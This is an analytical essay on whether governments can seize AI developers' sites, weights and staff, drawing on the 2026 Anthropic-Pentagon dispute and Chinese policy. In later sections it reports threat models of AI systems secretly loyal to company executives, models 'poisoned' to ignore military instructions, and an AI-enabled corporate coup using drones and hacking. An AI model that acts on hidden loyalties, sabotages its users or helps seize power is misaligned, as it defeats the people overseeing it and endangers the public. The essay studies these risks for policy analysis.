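# Can a state seize an AI developer's data centres and model weights?

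## What a state would be seizing, and for what purpose

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Its main product is a set of numbers, the model's weights, which it computes in data centres full of specialised chips and stores as files. Seizure means a state takes physical possession of the developer's sites, machines or stored weights against the company's will. As of December 2026, there is no public record of a government doing this to a leading developer. Governments have the obvious means to do it, since they control the land under the data centres, the grid that supplies them and the police who could enter them. Whether those means are enough depends on which parts of the company a state can get hold of and what it wants them for.

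### The parts of a working developer

During training, thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations, such as graphics processors, or GPUs) process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights until it performs well. During inference, accelerators load the finished weights and use them to answer requests. Both phases need machines, power and files in the same place at the same time, and people who know how to keep the system running.

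| Part | What it does | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | House the machines and carry off their heat | Fixed in place |
| Electricity supply | Feeds the site through grid connections, substations and sometimes its own gas turbines | Fixed in place |
| Network links | Join the accelerators into one large computer and connect the site to the outside | Fixed in place |
| Accelerators | Do the calculations | By lorry; nobody can copy them |
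| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Copyable |
| Encryption keys | Turn encrypted files back into usable ones | Copyable, and easy to destroy |
| Code | Runs the training and serves the finished model | Copyable |
| Data | Supplies the material for training | Copyable |
| Staff | Know how to make the rest work | Can leave on foot |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware, uses economists' terms to distinguish that hardware from training data, algorithms and trained models. Hardware is rivalrous, because only one party can have a given chip at a time. The others are non-rivalrous, because they can be copied without removing the original. A state that seizes a rack of accelerators therefore gains the hardware and deprives the company of it, whereas copying a weight file gives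 the state the file without taking it from the company. Even if police take the disk that held the file, they cannot tell for certain from the disk whether another copy exists.

The fixed parts are also easy to spot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers how inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty, compares the physical footprints of the inputs to an AI model. It rates those of high-end chips and electricity as relatively large, researchers and engineers as medium, and datasets and algorithms as small. Large AI data centres often have their own substations or stand next to a power plant. Police could presumably find whatever a treaty inspector can, although the paper notes that a developer could make its sites less conspicuous by spreading out its computing, and with it the power use.

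A few AI developers, including Google, own their computing power. Most developers in early 2024 rented theirs from cloud companies, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and outside China three firms dominated that market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A raid on the head office of a developer that rents would miss the accelerators, which would be in another company's building, quite possibly beside machines doing other customers' work. A state acting against the developer would therefore also have to deal with at least one cloud company.

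A state would find it harder to keep a lab's staff than to hold its buildings. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a leading lab, distinguishes talent from physical capital (land, turbines, chips) and digital capital (weights, datasets, training routines). A rival lab can use new GPUs immediately but may struggle with another company's training methods, because these often suit one particular model design and much of the most valuable know-how has never been written down. jhallard argues that a government can replace a chief executive but cannot make a researcher work eighty-hour weeks. This is one insider's view of American labs, whose researchers change employers freely.

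China's government is acting on a related worry. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, relayed a later Bloomberg report that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, but was not a general ban. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. Such rules keep people within the state's reach but do not make them work well for an owner they did not choose.

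### Denial, capture and exclusive control

Governments could seize a developer for different reasons, and what counts as success depends on the reason. Denial means the developer can no longer use the system. Capture means the state can use it. Exclusive control means the state can use it and nobody else has a working copy.

A state can achieve denial without capture, or capture without denial. Destroying the servers may stop the company from using the model, but it does not give the state a copy. If the state obtains a copy of the weights while the company carries on as before, it has captured the model without denying it to the company. Exclusive control requires both, and it also requires that no one else, such as a cloud provider, a customer or a thief, has a copy. That is impossible in practice for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, from the day it is released.

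Suppose that police enter the only site where a developer runs its newest model, cut the power, send the staff home and remove the disks. The company has no other machines able to run the model, so the service stops, and the state has achieved denial. But the weights on the disks are encrypted, the servers lost their working copy of the key when the power went off, and the two engineers who hold the spare are abroad. The state has therefore not captured the model, let alone gained exclusive control of it. Now suppose the engineers give up the key a week later. The state can then run the model, so it has captured it, but it still lacks exclusive control because the company keeps a backup in another country, with its own key. The denial will last only until the company rents enough accelerators there.

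What a state would need to seize also depends on what it wants to do with the model. To run a finished model, it needs the weights, the key, the software that serves the model and enough accelerators with power. To change how the model behaves, it also needs people who understand how the company trained it. jhallard illustrates the difference with a fictional sequel to the early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). In it, the department obtains Anthropic's latest model but cannot use it for some surveillance and weapons tasks, because training has built refusals into the weights. To train the next model, a state would also need the code, the data and much of the staff.

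Which of the three a government wants depends on what it fears. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe several futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. One of these futures is that halt, which is close to denial on a world scale because no developer may continue the dangerous work and no state needs to run the models. Another is a US national project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development everywhere. That calls for capture and something near exclusive control, since Barnett and Scher say the project would have to, among other things, keep a lead over other countries and keep the capabilities away from terrorists.

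*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures in several circumstances, which show a similar split between denial and capture. After a serious incident, such as a model enabling a major cyberattack, denial might be all the state needs. In a military crisis over Taiwan, or if a lab that had become indispensable resisted guidance on military work, the government would want to use the model, so it would need to capture it. The analysis also mentions labs that move their computing to offshore clusters. That case is the hardest for police to deal with, because the machines, and probably copies of the weights, are already outside the country.

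### From steering to seizure

Seizure is at the far end of a range of measures. The mildest is steering, in which a state directs a private company through official guidance, licences, purchasing and the supply of computing power without changing who owns it. Binding orders go further and can require a company to report a training run, hold back a model or serve the state's needs ahead of other customers. Requisition is a legal order that takes private property or services for public use, usually with compensation. Nationalisation transfers ownership of the company to the state.

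A state can take control of a company through a legal order, such as a nationalisation decree, without seizing anything if the managers open the doors and hand over the passwords. Seizure begins when they refuse and someone has to go in. It doesn't require a change of owner, since police can seize servers in a criminal case while the company still owns them.

The Cairo Review describes formal seizure as "only the outer edge of a broader continuum" and predicts that the United States would move along it in stages. The government would first seek visibility through reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then move to conditional permission, with a say over risky releases and who may use them. The third stage would be operational integration, involving classified development work, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalisation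 would become a serious option only if these measures disappointed the government, or after a crisis. In China, it predicts, even an emergency would first bring tighter licensing, a deeper official presence inside the firm, compulsory government access and control over the allocation of computing power.

Events in China in 2026 fit that description so far. In September, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that China's regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. Such an investigation can badly alarm a company without shutting down any of its servers.

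A practical reason to call seizure a last resort is that it puts a working company at risk, while milder measures give the state some use of that company. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has so many ways to direct private firms that it has little need to take one over, and that a takeover could drive off the researchers and slow the work. In the United States, a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that would be hard to resolve quickly. A government can also tighten a licence many times, but a single raid would warn every other developer and give them good reason to move their backups and keys somewhere safer.

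The part of this argument about China is an outside analyst's forecast. It is based on published policy, including official support for private firms and for their access to computing power, but peacetime policy is a weak guide to what leaders would do in a war.

### Why China is the leading case

China's party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, has very wide powers over companies but mostly does not own the country's AI technology. When DeepSeek first raised outside money, in June 2026, there was speculation that a state chip-investment fund, the "Big Fund", would lead the round. Instead the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself, which keeps him in control of a company worth some US$59 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Its rival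 Moonshot was worth US$30 billion at the time, and Zhipu was worth US$95 billion on the stock market. State-backed investment still sustains much of the country's technology sector, as *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes, so the word "private" needs some qualification. The party-state also faces few legal limits. Exit rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow it to keep citizens in the country for the sake of "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that the activities in question "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, 2026, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*). According to the Cairo Review, Beijing has the authority to nationalise its leading labs, but would find it difficult to do so without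 ruining what made them worth having. The review therefore describes the assumption, held by many people in Washington, that Beijing could nationalise them overnight as "both partly true and mostly misleading".

### What "at will" would have to mean

A state with enough time and force can take almost any building on its territory. The claim that it can seize an AI developer at will is much stronger, because it means the state could act whenever it chose and get what it came for. For that to be true, the seizure would have to be lawful or unopposed, quick, complete and affordable.

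A state can meet the first condition in two ways. The law may allow the seizure, so that no court obstructs it, or everyone who could stop it may choose not to try. A government that faces independent courts needs either a statute that will survive a legal challenge or a company that decides not to bring one, while a government that doesn't face them can act on a weak legal basis.

Seizing the weights in time depends as much on how quickly the developer can send them abroad or destroy the encryption key, after the first sign of trouble, as on how quickly the police act. Both sides need longer to act on hardware. jhallard thinks a government could transfer existing computing capacity to another lab within weeks, if that lab can run it, whereas new chip orders take months or years.

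How much a state must seize depends on its aim. Capture requires one readable copy of the weights and one cluster able to run it. Denial requires reaching every place from which the developer could start again. Exclusive control is far more demanding, because the state must reach every copy that anyone holds and know that it has done so, and it is very hard to confirm that no other copy of a file exists.

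A state considering a seizure has to weigh much more than compensation. Services stop, staff resign, and investors may mark down every other developer in the country once they have seen the state take one. jhallard's scenario ends with a government in control of a company that has fallen behind its competitors. A state at war might accept that result to keep a model out of an enemy's hands, but a state that wanted the best model in the world would suffer the same losses without getting it.

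## The view that control of territory is enough

The simplest view is that a state can obviously seize an AI developer, because the company is inside its borders and has no army. Its supporters tend to argue from how governments respond to threats on their territory. Much of the recent writing dates from March 2026, just after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

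### Property and force

The technology analyst Ben Thompson gave the bluntest version of this view in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He calls international law fake because nobody stands above nation-states to enforce it. What a state can get away with depends on whom it can coerce, he argues, so the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he writes, "the U.S. would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". To the extent that AI is that powerful, Thompson sees only two outcomes. Either Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about the use of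 its models to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Thompson applied the same reasoning to property a little later, on the technology talk show TBPN. He said that all rights and laws depend on people agreeing to follow them, and that the final say belongs to "those who successfully inflict violence". He ultimately pays his taxes, he said, because otherwise someone with guns would come to his house. On this account, a developer's legal title to its servers is no obstacle to the state, because the title has force only to the extent that the state is willing to protect it.

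The essay annoyed a lot of people. John Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel, whom Gruber quotes, called it a case for fascism. Thompson told TBPN that he was describing what governments do, not endorsing it. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, thinks the essay moves from description to endorsement. He grants that its prediction may be largely correct. The prediction is the part that matters for whether a state can seize a developer.

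Wiblin's stronger objection is that a government that really believed companies were building private nuclear weapons would presumably act against the whole industry, worry about leaks to China and ask Congress for new powers. Washington instead punished one company over a contract while offering work to its competitors. It is not clear that Washington was frightened, so the episode is weak evidence of what a frightened government would do.

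Noah Smith, an economics writer and a friend of Amodei's, reaches the same conclusion from the definition of a state. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* he argues that a nation-state must keep a monopoly on the use of force, or it can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. For this reason, an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun. Nobody may own a nuclear bomb either, because even though one bomb would not defeat the US military, its owner could destroy a city. People in the AI industry expect their systems to become at least that powerful. Smith concludes that a developer must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and that "there is simply no third option". He applies this to every kind of government, and names the Chinese Communist Party among those that would otherwise end up taking orders from AI companies.

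Alex Karp and Spencer Ackerman both assume that a government could take the AI companies if it decided to. Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Ackerman, writing from the left, wants the companies to be taken. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and proposes to compensate them with "$20 and bus fare".

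These writers mostly establish that a state would have a motive for seizure. Thompson concedes that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military". A company whose AI could defeat an army would give the state its best reason for a seizure, but would also be the hardest company to seize. In Smith's worst case, governments are already subordinate to the owners of superintelligent AI, and sending the police would not help. Control of territory is therefore enough only if the state acts early, while the company still depends on buildings, power and employees within the state's reach. But the government would then be acting on a forecast, and would have to persuade officials, and perhaps judges, that the forecast is right.

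### Why a developer would struggle to leave

A developer that expected a seizure might try to move abroad first. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the US government could quite easily stop such a move. To escape American pressure fully, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. If it rented from an American cloud provider after moving, the government would still have leverage over it.

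Chips are the bulkiest thing a developer would have to move abroad. Under the Export Administration Regulations, moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and the president can change the list of controlled items without asking Congress. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a leading developer would have to move millions out of data centres that the government can easily watch.

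To block the developer's funds, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest. Redwood Research expects courts and officials to read the act broadly enough to cover AI leaving US control, and expects that the government could use it to block transfers of model weights as well as funds. The same rules would bind the cloud companies, banks, shipping firms and advisers needed for a move, so the developer would have to do nearly everything alone.

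An AI developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks a company that did this would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all of their AI sites in the United States. Building elsewhere would take new chips, and the US government could threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they sold the company any. Every major international bank wants to do business in the United States, so even paying salaries would be difficult. If the company left its weights and other intellectual property behind, it would lose much of its progress, because what individuals remember is probably not enough to compete with. If it took them, its leaders would risk arrest, and a highly capable model that appeared abroad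 without a long training run would look suspicious.

In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht wants other democracies to offer developers better conditions, but he too dismisses the idea that Anthropic might "just up and leave".

The case is strong for chips and money but weaker for weights. Investigators who found a suspicious model abroad would learn that a file had crossed the border too late to stop it. The threat of prison may deter someone from copying the file, but it does not recover a file that has already been taken. Redwood Research also says it found no good estimates of where every leading developer's computing power is, although it is fairly confident about planned data centres.

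This also depends on the government wanting to use these powers, and the Trump administration has been relaxed about selling chips abroad. Replying to a reader of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* on the forum LessWrong, its author accepted this as weak evidence that officials might be more permissive than the essay assumes. But chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States, and a developer's departure would take them away. A government can also stop chip sales later, but it would struggle to make a company come back.

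Redwood Research calls preventing a developer from leaving the country "significantly easier" than nationalising it, and does not claim that a government able to do the first could also do the second. Under existing precedent, a president would need Congress's agreement to take over a private company, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that could have authorised a takeover have lapsed. An American developer could therefore be unable to leave even if the president could not lawfully take it over without Congress.

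### The argument in four premises

Put together, the territorial view looks like this:

1. Training and running leading AI models at scale takes large sites full of accelerators.
2. A developer cannot hide sites of that size.
3. The state controls access to the sites and to the electricity they use.
4. The state can arrest the people who run them, or stop them from leaving.

People who hold this view conclude that the state can seize the developer whenever it chooses. How far each premise supports that conclusion depends on whether the state wants to stop the developer from using the model (denial), to use the model itself (capture), or to have the only working copy (exclusive control).

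| Premise | Denial | Capture | Exclusive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at scale needs large sites | Strong support: without a site, the service stops | Some: the state gains machines to run the model on | None: a stored copy needs very little space |
| Large sites are visible | Strong: police know where to go | Some: they can find the servers, but not the keys | None: a spare copy could be anywhere |
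| The state controls access and power | Strong: closing the doors or cutting the supply may be enough | Some: entry yields disks, perhaps encrypted ones | Little: it covers copies at known sites only |
| The state can arrest staff | Some: arrests slow down a restart | Strong: staff hold keys and know-how | Some: staff may know where other copies are |

The premises about sites make a good case that a state can deny use of the model, provided that all the sites able to run it are in the state's territory. Control of the electricity is less useful for capturing the model, because cutting the power can wipe a server's working copy of the encryption key. A state that wanted the model would do better to enter while the power is on and the engineers are present, which takes much more preparation than shutting down a substation.

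The power to arrest people can give a state information that control of a building can't. An engineer in custody can give up a key or explain how the system works. She can also list every copy of the weights that she knows about, which is about as close as control of territory can bring the state to exclusive control of the weights. But nobody can check that the list is complete. She may have left something out on purpose, or a colleague may have made a copy without telling her.

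### Why the view looks stronger for China

The clearest difference between the two countries is in how far they restrict people's movement. Redwood Research accepts that the American measures it describes would probably not stop individuals from leaving with their own money. China already requires some leading AI staff at private companies to get approval before they travel. 黃 reported that such limits used to fall mostly on executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some prominent academics. Beijing plans to add more people over time.

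China's exit rules, in force since September 2026, go further. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that they cover citizens who break technology export rules, and that someone who commits crimes abroad that endanger national security can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after coming home. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, says the rules are aimed at illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. An engineer who carried a developer's weights to another country would presumably be among the main targets.

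Beijing has also acted beyond its own territory. In April 2026 it blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots. Moving a company's registered address abroad evidently does not free it from Chinese control if the founders, or their families, still have reason to fear the Chinese authorities.

Power over territory is also more divided in the United States than in China. *The End of Jensen* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026) describes how opposition to data centres shaped the November midterm elections. Texas accounts for more than a quarter of the US data-centre capacity that companies plan to build by 2030. Its governor declared a moratorium on new data-centre permits in September, and the candidate who beat him has promised to stop construction. Voters in several places removed local officials for approving data centres. These are real powers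 over land, but they belong to state and local politicians and mostly concern sites that have not been built. The power to refuse a building permit does not include the right to enter a working data centre. In China, the party-state can at least try to direct local officials, the police and the company through one chain of command.

The United States has more leverage than China over a developer that moves abroad. Redwood Research's argument about exit relies heavily on American influence over the chip supply chain, which would affect a developer wherever it went. Beijing has nothing comparable. China has plenty of electricity, as Thompson and Sharp point out, but US export controls keep it short of leading-edge chips. A Chinese developer that got its engineers and weights out might find better hardware abroad than it had at home, if other governments let it buy any. Although the party-state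 has firmer control over what is inside the country, it has less to threaten a company with once it has left, so it is especially important for Beijing to act before anyone leaves. The travel rules suggest that officials know this.

### From stopping a company to running it

The territorial view is right that a state can obtain several of the parts needed to run a model. That is enough to stop the developer, since the state has to take away only one part that the company cannot replace. But to run the model, the state has to obtain every part and get them working together.

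Suppose, for illustration, that a raid has an independent 90 per cent chance of securing each of the five parts needed to run a model. It would then have a 99.999 per cent chance of securing at least one part, but only about a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of securing all five. In a real raid the chances would be linked, since a company with enough warning to hide its keys would probably also have sent away its engineers. That could make the odds better or worse, but a state would still need to succeed at more things to run the model than to stop it.

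Thompson's essay leaves this gap open. Destroying Anthropic would deny others the model but would also leave the government without it. Removing Amodei would change who gives the orders, but the government would get what it wants only if the remaining managers and staff obeyed those orders.

The nuclear comparison also fails to show that control of territory is enough, as Thompson argued on TBPN. Governments can track and intercept nuclear material, and they can usually tell when a country such as Iran is trying to build an enrichment plant. Weights and software are harder to track and intercept. The US government also built nuclear weapons itself, so it never had to take them from a company. AI developers depend on private customers because their costs are so high. By Thompson's figures, government contracts are worth single-digit billions of dollars, while the industry's capital spending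 is approaching a trillion dollars a year. He compares this with the early days of the chipmaker Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce was happy to sell chips to the government but would not design them for it, partly because the orders would be too small to cover the cost. A state that seized a developer and cut off its private customers could keep running the existing model, but it would need another way to pay for the next one.

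A state that can stop an AI developer from operating cannot always take over its systems. It has the best chance when the developer's staff cooperate, because they can supply keys and know-how that the police cannot find by searching the building. The best reply from those who think control of territory is enough relies on this cooperation.

### Whether a threat would do instead

A state that can ruin a company may never need to enter its buildings. Managers who believe the threat will hand over the weights and keys, keep the staff at work and let the state use the model on the state's terms. This amounts to capturing the company while it keeps running. It is Thompson's first option, in which Anthropic accepts a subservient position, and it is much better for a government than the second.

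In Noahpinion, Noah Smith reads the American government's move against Anthropic this way. Rigorous enforcement of the supply-chain label could have cut the company off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and perhaps killed it. Smith thought the move was more of a threat than an all-out attack. Anthropic had already resumed talks with the military when he wrote, and he expected an agreement.

A threat like this works only if the company believes the state would carry it out. That is harder to believe when the state wants the model for itself, because carrying out the threat would wreck what it wants. The Pentagon could avoid this problem because OpenAI had agreed to supply models for its classified systems, so the military could do without Anthropic's. A government with only one capable developer would be in a weaker position, and the developer's managers would know it. The threat is also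 weaker if a court might block it. Wiblin noted in late March that legal analysts gave Anthropic a good chance of winning, which is a reason to expect more defiance from American companies than from Chinese ones.

A threat to one company also affects others. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, summed up the Pentagon's message to every investor and company in America as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". Some companies will comply in advance, as the government would hope, but others will conclude that they should keep a copy of their weights somewhere the government can't reach. A threat can get the state a working model and helpful staff, but it can't get the state exclusive control, because it doesn't work on people who have copies the state doesn't know about.

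No government is publicly known to have seized a leading developer. This is only weak evidence against the territorial view, because if threats usually succeed, seizures should be rare even where the state could easily carry one out. It isn't evidence for the view either, since seizures would be just as rare if governments had concluded that they would fail.

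## The view that a capable developer could slip out of reach

People who doubt that a state could seize a leading developer whenever it liked make three claims. Weights are files, so someone may copy them and move the copy elsewhere before the police arrive. A developer can spread its computing across many sites and countries, so closing one of them may not stop it. And the state may come to depend so heavily on the developer's AI that acting against the developer would do the state too much harm, or would be impossible.

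The claims about copying and spreading are technical, and the evidence on them is mostly about files and power supplies. The claim about dependence differs in that nothing has to leave the country. The servers, weights and staff would all stay within reach of the police, who could no longer manage without the company.

### When the police need the company

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made the argument in *Could a company overpower nations?*, a 2026 post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She starts with the example of cars, which police need because criminals have them. Software developers already have to use AI to find and patch flaws, because other people's AI can find the same flaws quickly. Auditors may need AI to catch fraud that happens too fast and too often for people to follow. If drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, police may need AI surveillance and drones of their own.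 She expects that every country's military will eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against everyone else's.

People who build the technology agree with this part, though they have a stake in it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that we will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents in real time (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2026).

A state that needs AI may not need any particular company's AI. Cotra accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and she calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable". But she worries that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in months will cover much more progress. For example, if two companies are three months apart and research becomes ten times faster, the leader's advantage will soon equal two and a half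 years of progress at the old pace. An army that relied on the second company's model for protection against the leader's would then be in serious trouble.

At that point, Cotra writes, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", and the police and the military would be "wholly reliant on this one company". She describes two ways this could go wrong. The company might train its AI to put the chief executive's orders above the chain of command and then sell it to the government, which would be relying on double agents. Or the company might keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

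Cotra writes about corporate power in general and does not discuss raids on data centres, but her argument implies that a government would plan such a raid using communications, surveillance and cyber defences that ran on the company's own model. If the company withdrew the service, or the police interrupted it by accident, the state would lose its protection against everyone else's AI, which would make the seizure very damaging to the state. If the systems were also loyal to the company, they might warn it or refuse to help the government, and the seizure could fail.

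### Loyalty and exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. A large part of the paper covers how a company could get beyond a state's reach. They point out that even dictators need other people to enforce their orders. If autonomous drones and robots replace soldiers, a government's ability to use force depends on whom those machines obey.

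A machine has a secret loyalty, in their terms, if it appears to serve the army while working for someone else. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at the company that built it. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models could do the same to their successors. This could happen long before the army bought anything. The army would test what it bought, but if one company were far ahead, that company could become both the main supplier of AI for military systems and the only organisation expert enough to check them.

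In April 2025 the three researchers thought it would be very difficult to hide such a loyalty in a prominent model, because the technical work would involve too many people. The Pentagon has since worried about cruder sabotage. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in March 2026 that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military or ignored instructions, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. That possibility helped persuade him to look for other suppliers.

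A company's leaders would not need hidden loyalties if they alone had access to the strongest AI. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects them to hold back the most dangerous capabilities for much longer. A company with far better hacking tools than the state's could break into military systems. Those systems might share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them. The company might not have to defeat the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

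One of Forethought's fictional scenarios resembles a failed seizure. A company automates its own research, then most other work, and builds factories and a large robot workforce. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build tiny drones and uses them against military and government officials. By then, controlling the land under the data centres is of little use to the state. But the company has raised trillions of dollars and built a vast industrial base, which a government would almost certainly notice. For comparison, no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

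Forethought's argument can also favour the state. Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and worries about an army of machines that obeys only the president. A president with such an army could raid an AI company without persuading any police officers to take part. Automation helps a developer resist seizure only if the developer, and not the government, controls whom the machines obey.

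### Dependence without superintelligence

The political scientist Henry Farrell argues that contracting out public work erodes the state's capacity to act alone. In Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, written during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, he says governments used to have more and better data than companies and were better at using it. Now companies have far more data and the best tools for handling it, and governments struggle to carry out even basic functions without them.

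The government can replace some contractors. The Trump administration has moved data work from firms such as Booz Allen and Accenture to Palantir. But Farrell calls other contractors "effectively irreplaceable" because they know so much about a particular system and have built their own products so deeply into it. He illustrates the government's dependence on them with a telephone call about Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, which Ukraine was using in the war. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, thanked Musk for his efforts and pleaded for a few weeks to work out a contract. The Pentagon had plenty of ways to hurt Musk's companies, but it needed the service to stay on.

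Farrell does not conclude that such companies are safe. He thinks the administration's reliance on AI companies is a large part of why it wanted to discipline Anthropic, since a president who wants to run the government from the top cannot easily tolerate a contractor that sets its own terms. He also asks how the call to Musk would have gone if the government had recently forced another technology company to supply what it wanted. Dependence therefore gives a government reason both to be careful with a company and to bring it under control.

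### How long Claude protected Anthropic

The dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is the closest this argument has come to a real test. Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. After the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a hint that the company might cut off access. Ma reported that Michael told a podcast this was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders, who realised they depended on one software provider and had no alternative.

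Dependence on Anthropic slowed the government but did not stop it from acting. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The military went on using Claude in the war against Iran. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting (Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*), but signing a contract did not give the military a working replacement. Michael explained in May that fitting a model into a protected military system takes much more work than running it on a public cloud (Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026).

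Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre, reported that the department had stopped using the company's tools. The change had taken a little over seven months, longer than the president allowed but not a long time for a large military to replace software it was using in a war.

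It is harder to know what was lost in the change. Michael said that users of Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that had relied on Claude, preferred the newer OpenAI models. Palantir, which runs Maven, also has an interest in saying that the change went well, and its technology chief said so on CBS in October (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

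One episode suggests the opposite. In April Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it widely. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources who said the National Security Agency, part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, was using the model. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), also from Axios, reports that the White House was negotiating wider access for the government. The state could replace Claude because rivals sold something similar, but parts of the government went back to Anthropic within weeks when it had a model that officials thought they could not get elsewhere.

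Here the government stopped buying a product, a much milder step than seizing the company that makes it. If a raid had shut Anthropic down in March, the military would have lost Claude in an afternoon, during a war, with no replacement ready.

### What the company needs from everyone else

A developer that depends on others for electricity, chips and banking cannot easily exploit a state's dependence on it. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, he declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with the company. A strict version of that order could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power. But in the same statement Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep supplying the department, so for a while he still needed the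 company's product even as he threatened its suppliers.

If both sides can hurt each other, the one that can hold out longer has the advantage. A ministry can usually work more slowly for a few months without the AI, while an AI company without electricity or a bank account would stop serving its customers almost at once. This strongly favours the state as long as losing the AI is merely inconvenient. Under Cotra's conditions the loss would be more serious, because an army without its only effective cyber defence might suffer terrible damage within days, before the company ran out of anything it needed.

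A state can prepare by buying from several companies. Michael said in March that he wanted every leading developer on the same terms because "I need redundancy", and by May his department had deals with eight. Defense One quoted an Oracle executive as saying that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". Forethought recommends the same policy as protection against secret loyalties, but in one of its own scenarios, an army has several AI advisers to choose from and most of its personnel use the same one because it is better. Contracts with other developers help only if their models are good enough and people already know how to use them.

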